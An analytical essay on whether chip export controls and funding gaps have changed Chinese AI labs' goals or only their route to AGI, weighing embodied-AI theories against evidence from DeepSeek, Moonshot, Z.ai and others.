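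The third is openness, where the evidence has become less clear since Chan wrote in February 2026. He expected a racing government to make its labs keep their best models to themselves. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some unreleased ones.

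Lab leaders told Graylin that same month that nobody had pressed them to close their models. He thinks they may not have known about the plan, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than it sounds. Xi praised open source in Shanghai, and Schaefer thinks Xi has good reasons to keep supporting it, because free Chinese models make developers around the world depend on Chinese technology. In November, MiniMax's founder was still promising to publish models until AGI arrives, which suggests he didn't expect a ban.

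Even a strict export rule would leave Beijing's motive unclear. Beijing might want to protect a lead in a race, but Arcesati notes that it might also be worried about losing know-how or about models that behave dangerously. The rule's details would help distinguish these motives. A ban on publishing models with dangerous hacking or biology capabilities would suggest concern about safety, while a rule that kept the best models in China and moved scarce chips to the labs building them would look much more like part of a race.

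## Does scarce computing power change the goal or only the route?

US export controls and the Chinese government's preference for Huawei leave Chinese labs with fewer good chips than they want. The shortage's effect on their aims is less clear.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What the shortage does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Puts frontier research out of reach, so labs turn to applications | The labs with the fewest chips give up first |
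| Efficiency | Leaves the goal alone and forces labs to find cheaper methods | Labs spend what they save on larger models and more experiments |
| Changed belief | Persuades researchers that AGI needs something other than enormous training runs | Labs short of chips move to world models and robots, and labs with plenty of chips don't |
| Money, customers and policy | Matters less than who pays for the work | Firms with the same chips but different funding choose different goals |

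More than one of these explanations can be true, since a shortage might drive one company out of frontier research and make another more efficient. But they lead to different predictions about what any single lab would do with another 50,000 chips.

### Qian's argument that China has a different idea of AGI

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, makes the fullest case that scarce computing power changes what labs believe. She starts with the dominant theory in American labs, which is that AI will become good enough at coding and research to build its own successor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is aiming to reach that point by 2028. Under this theory, a shortage of chips is a severe handicap because each round of improvement consists of experiments run on computers.

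Chinese researchers, she finds, more often describe a loop that runs through the physical world. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, explained it in an interview shortly before his company's listing. In his version a lab first builds a "brain" and then gives it hands and feet. The loop has four parts:

1. **A multimodal model perceives.** Text gives only a second-hand account of the world, so the model also takes in images, sound and other signals.
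2. **A world model predicts.** Reasoning models search for an answer by writing out steps in language. A world model instead predicts the next state of a scene, such as whether a cup will slide or tip over when a gripper pushes it.
3. **A robot acts.** Real objects behave in more complicated ways than simulated ones, and handling them produces data that nobody had to write down first.
4. **The result changes the model.** If the cup tips when the model expected it to slide, the model learns from the mistake and tries again.

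Many prominent scientists support some part of this. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from people, then from the virtual world and finally from the physical one. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab, predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. Alibaba has released a model for controlling robots, and its affiliate Ant has released another, which it called a step towards AGI. Local governments have paid for training centres where people steer hundreds of robots through everyday tasks to record the data.

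Chips matter less in this theory because they are no longer the slowest part of the process. A faster chip lets a lab run more coding experiments in a day, but it can't make a robot fold shirts much faster. Progress would depend more on how many robots a country can build and how many workplaces will use them, which suits China's manufacturers. The loop is also slow, so Chinese chipmakers would have time to catch up.

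Qian argues that labs without enough chips have a strong incentive to believe such a theory. She thinks the shortage, the state's emphasis on deployment and real conviction probably developed together, and she doesn't accuse anyone of insincerity. She also applies the argument to the United States, which has plenty of chips but less manufacturing than China, and whose labs prefer a theory that favours chips.

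Some recent news supports her. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Chip Squeeze Is Real. So Is the Strategic Bet* that in the first few days of December 2026, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were all found to be recruiting for embodied AI. DeepSeek and MiniMax had advertised jobs, while Moonshot had approached candidates through its own employees. Zhou considers this partly a forced retreat and partly a bet on a field where a thousand more GPUs would make less difference.

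### Evidence against a change of belief

Chinese researchers were already pursuing both large models and other routes to general AI when they could still buy Nvidia's best chips. In July 2022, three months before the first broad chip controls, *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described work at about 30 Chinese organisations on several routes, including imitating the brain and connecting it to computers. Large models already received most of the money and attention. Alibaba's research academy had announced one with a trillion parameters in 2021 and said it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model.

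Scientists who doubt language models also give reasons unrelated to chips. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Zhu Songchun, who compares the achievements of China's large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He thinks such models lack causal reasoning and human values, and he wants to build the values in. The government also has reason to like this idea, because large models are hard to censor. Western critics, who face no export controls, raise many of the same technical objections.

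The shortage may still have helped the idea spread. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces government support for embodied AI back to at least May 2023, less than eight months after the first controls. But that was six months after the release of ChatGPT, which gave officials another reason to write new AI policies.

Labs with the most computing power also invest in world models, which suggests that the chip shortage did not produce the belief in them. Qian names ByteDance, which has more computing power than any other Chinese company, as one of the heaviest investors. She also notes that Google DeepMind, which has far more chips than any Chinese lab, builds world models.

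DeepSeek is a problem for the theory from the other direction. Liang Wenfeng complains about chips as much as anyone, but in the leaked minutes he puts coding agents first and robots last, and he doubts that world models raise the ceiling of intelligence. He wants each model to help build the next one, which is much closer to the American theory than to Zhang Peng's loop. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the minutes as genuine, which makes them more credible.

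Other frontier labs have similar priorities. Moonshot used its best recent opportunity to train a much larger language model. Z.ai's Tang Jie expects AI to master long tasks on computers before it moves into the physical world. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that he announced a new AGI research programme to his staff in July 2026. Alibaba's experiments with self-improving models also ran entirely on computers, although Eddie Wu had talked about data from factories.

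Qian concedes much of this. She writes that DeepSeek has no clear interest in robots, that Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and that nearly all the frontier companies are investing more in such agents. She answers that any company would want AI to write its software, whatever it believed about AGI. That is true but doesn't explain why Liang ranks robots last.

Some supporters of the theory go further than she does. Caixin's commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (May 2026) said that leading researchers and companies were "quietly abandoning the scaling laws". Two months later, Moonshot released a model with nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor, and reports soon followed that ByteDance and Alibaba were planning models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

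Robots may also need more computing power than the theory assumes. Alvin Graylin, writing with colleagues about the Shanghai conference, says that China has a real advantage in robot hardware that Washington underestimates. He thinks the real limit is software and training, the part of robotics most exposed to chip restrictions, and he advises against judging Chinese progress by the number of robots shipped. *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, finds that Chinese makers of humanoid robots depend on Nvidia's chips and software.

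Large general-purpose models are also getting better at controlling robots. Zhou reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 64.9% of tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although neither company had trained its model specifically for robots. If such results carry over to real machines, the labs with the most computing power may get models that control robots well as a by-product of their general work.

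General models' abilities don't yet carry over fully to robots. A researcher at a Chinese robotics lab told Zhou that general models could take five minutes or more on a task that a specialised model finished in under 30 seconds. The general models tended to do all the work with one hand and use the camera on the other for a better view, which was clever but slow. Data from real robots might help to fix this. Qian's theory could therefore be right about the last stage of the work, even if the earlier stages need as many chips as American labs think.

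The shortage of computing power has probably made an old idea more attractive, especially to scientists who need a research programme they can run with what they have. So far the idea has not displaced language models at the frontier labs. In China, the view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity is a stronger rival to the idea than the American theory of AGI is. Kai-Fu Lee popularised this view in a 2018 book, and American Affairs, a US policy journal, considers it the most influential Chinese view of AI.

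### Brookings' three races

Brookings accepts that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models, but argues that they compete mainly in three other ways.

- **Efficiency:** Chinese labs get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power.
- **Adoption:** Labs give models away to attract developers and then sell services around them. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have overtaken those of American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
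- **Physical integration:** Companies put AI into cars, robots and phones. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a handset whose assistant can operate apps by itself, although phones of this kind have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps.

Brookings attributes this partly to necessity, since Chinese companies have fewer chips and less money, and partly to government policy. It concludes that China is making "a fundamentally different bet" on the future of AI.

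This is a fairly good description of what Chinese companies do, but efficiency is a poor example of a separate race, since Moonshot and DeepSeek both use the computing power they save to train larger models. A lab can clearly pursue efficiency and scale together. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that Chinese firms were still competing aggressively on price while their models grew.

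Adoption is harder to classify as a goal or a route. Free models attract developers, whose complaints and suggestions help a lab improve the next version, so a lab that wants AGI also has reasons to seek users. But serving them takes chips, and DeepSeek seems willing to disappoint some users, which a company competing mainly for adoption would try to avoid.

Physical integration is the most distinct of the three, largely because different companies do it. Brookings' examples include the carmakers Nio and BYD and the robot maker Unitree, none of which is trying to train the world's best language model. Companies in the same country can pursue different goals, so Unitree's success in selling robots is weak evidence about DeepSeek's aims.

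### The gap in money

The strongest alternative to the explanations based on chips is that Chinese labs are poor. 未尽研究 estimates that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot together have just over $2 billion in annualised revenue, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate relies partly on market rumours about the Chinese companies, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap.

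At the recent price of $7.19 an hour, renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year costs about $63,000. If they had spent all their revenue on these chips, the three Chinese companies could have rented about 32,000 in total, and OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 million. So even without export controls, the Chinese start-ups could not have matched the American labs' computing power out of their own income.

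The problem lies partly in the Chinese market, where Graylin found that text chatbots and assistants earn little, while people and businesses do pay for video generation. Foreign customers have become the main source of growth for Chinese labs. The two obvious choices for a lab that needs income are therefore to sell video tools at home or coding agents abroad, and MiniMax does both. Alibaba, whose cloud also runs models from other developers, was earning only about $7.3 billion a year from AI products.

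A lab's customers can influence its research. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 mainly by doing more reinforcement learning on the same base model it used for GLM-5.2. 未尽研究 thinks this suits Z.ai's business because many of its government and corporate customers run the models on their own computers, often with Chinese chips, and a larger model would cost them more. But Z.ai is also trying to finish a model with about 3 trillion parameters, so these customers have not stopped it from trying to build larger ones.

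Investors have so far made up for much of the missing income. In August, the three start-ups were together worth about $188 billion, around 90 times their revenue. 未尽研究 says this ratio is clearly higher than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and warns that it will be hard to keep raising money if revenue doesn't catch up.

For DeepSeek, money is no longer the main limit. It raised about 50 billion yuan in its first funding round and, as IT之家 reported, at least 100 billion in its second, twice the target that 未尽研究 gave in August. At the same rental price, that roughly 150 billion yuan would pay for about 350,000 B300s for a year, if anyone could legally supply them. That is many times the computing power Liang said he had. Lack of money is a much better explanation for a lab like 01.AI, which had about $14 million in revenue when it gave up training the largest models.

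Money and chips are hard to separate because each affects the other. A lab with few chips trains a weaker model, earns less from it and then has less to spend on the next one. Some of the apparent effect of money may therefore be an indirect effect of the export controls.

### Testing the explanations on companies

In 2024, Moonshot and 01.AI were both young start-ups without an older business to support them, and both had used chips from Alibaba. 01.AI may have had the better start, since it had reportedly stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export controls. Yet its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, cancelled his largest model that year and turned towards applications. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, kept AGI as his goal even though he got only about 3% of the way to the training run he had predicted.

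A shortage of chips evidently doesn't force a lab to scale back its ambitions. Funding seems to explain the difference better, because Moonshot found investors who would pay for large training runs, while Lee doubted that a start-up could justify such spending. But Yang's persistence may also be why those investors chose Moonshot. Timing matters too, because Lee made his decision before investors saw from DeepSeek's R1 how much a Chinese lab could achieve.

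Once Moonshot had more good chips, some of them outside China, it trained Kimi K3, a far larger model than K2. We would expect this if the efficiency explanation is right. A company that had settled for applications could have used the new chips to serve more customers with a smaller model.

But other things changed in the same year. 未尽研究 says that Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and its training methods improved greatly. Nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's training took place abroad. More computing power made K3 possible, but the comparison can't show that offshore chips are why Moonshot chose to build it.

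Adding more companies wouldn't solve these problems, because there are only about ten and they differ in their founders, funding and customers as well as their chips. An interest in AI can also lead a company to acquire chips, rather than the reverse. Liang's hedge fund bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls because he was already curious about AI. And every Chinese lab has faced the same controls, so there is no unaffected Chinese lab for comparison.

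Cohere, a Canadian start-up, can buy any Nvidia chip it can pay for, yet it has concentrated on business customers. This suggests a company can choose applications even without a chip shortage, though one Canadian firm is weak evidence of what Baidu or MiniMax would do with more chips.

### What looser controls would do

Supporters of export controls care about this question because they want to limit what Chinese labs can build. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than chips themselves. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and CSIS cites estimates that a single frontier model could require millions by 2030. If those estimates are right, a lab with limited access to chips could fall further behind even if its methods improved every year.

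Suppose Washington let Chinese companies buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford, and Beijing allowed the imports. Each explanation predicts a different result:

- **Retreat:** Companies that gave up frontier research would return to it. The clearest sign would be 01.AI or Baichuan training a large general-purpose model again.
- **Efficiency:** The labs that already want AGI would train larger models sooner and run more experiments. They would keep their cheaper methods, and their models would catch up with American ones more quickly.
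- **Changed belief:** The result would depend on how sincere the belief is. Labs that had adopted it for convenience would lose interest in robots, while committed ones would use the chips for world models and simulations.
- **Money, customers and policy:** Poorer firms would buy few extra chips, and most of those would serve customers. Rich companies such as ByteDance would gain the most.

Washington's looser policy on the H200 tested very little of this, because so few of the chips seem to have reached China.

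The tighter rule on remote access may be a better test because it affects companies unequally. Moonshot expects long delays if it loses its foreign computing power, while Liang says that DeepSeek builds its own clusters. If Moonshot's next model is late or small and DeepSeek's is not, a shortage of chips will be a more likely cause than a change of ambition. The comparison will still be imperfect, because DeepSeek has far more money than Moonshot and American labs are cracking down on distillation at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports.

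How labs divide the remaining chips will be just as informative. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that DeepSeek had begun limiting free users of its chatbot by cutting off long conversations, capping daily use and restricting message length. DeepSeek could be protecting its research or making room for paying customers. If it also turned away paying customers while keeping its experiments running, the commercial explanation would no longer work.

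The new robotics teams will test Qian's argument. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot can each hire a few dozen specialists without changing direction, and Liang always expected to work on robots eventually. But if the teams keep growing through 2027 while the labs cut back on training language models, the shortage of computing power will have changed the labs' goal as well as their route.
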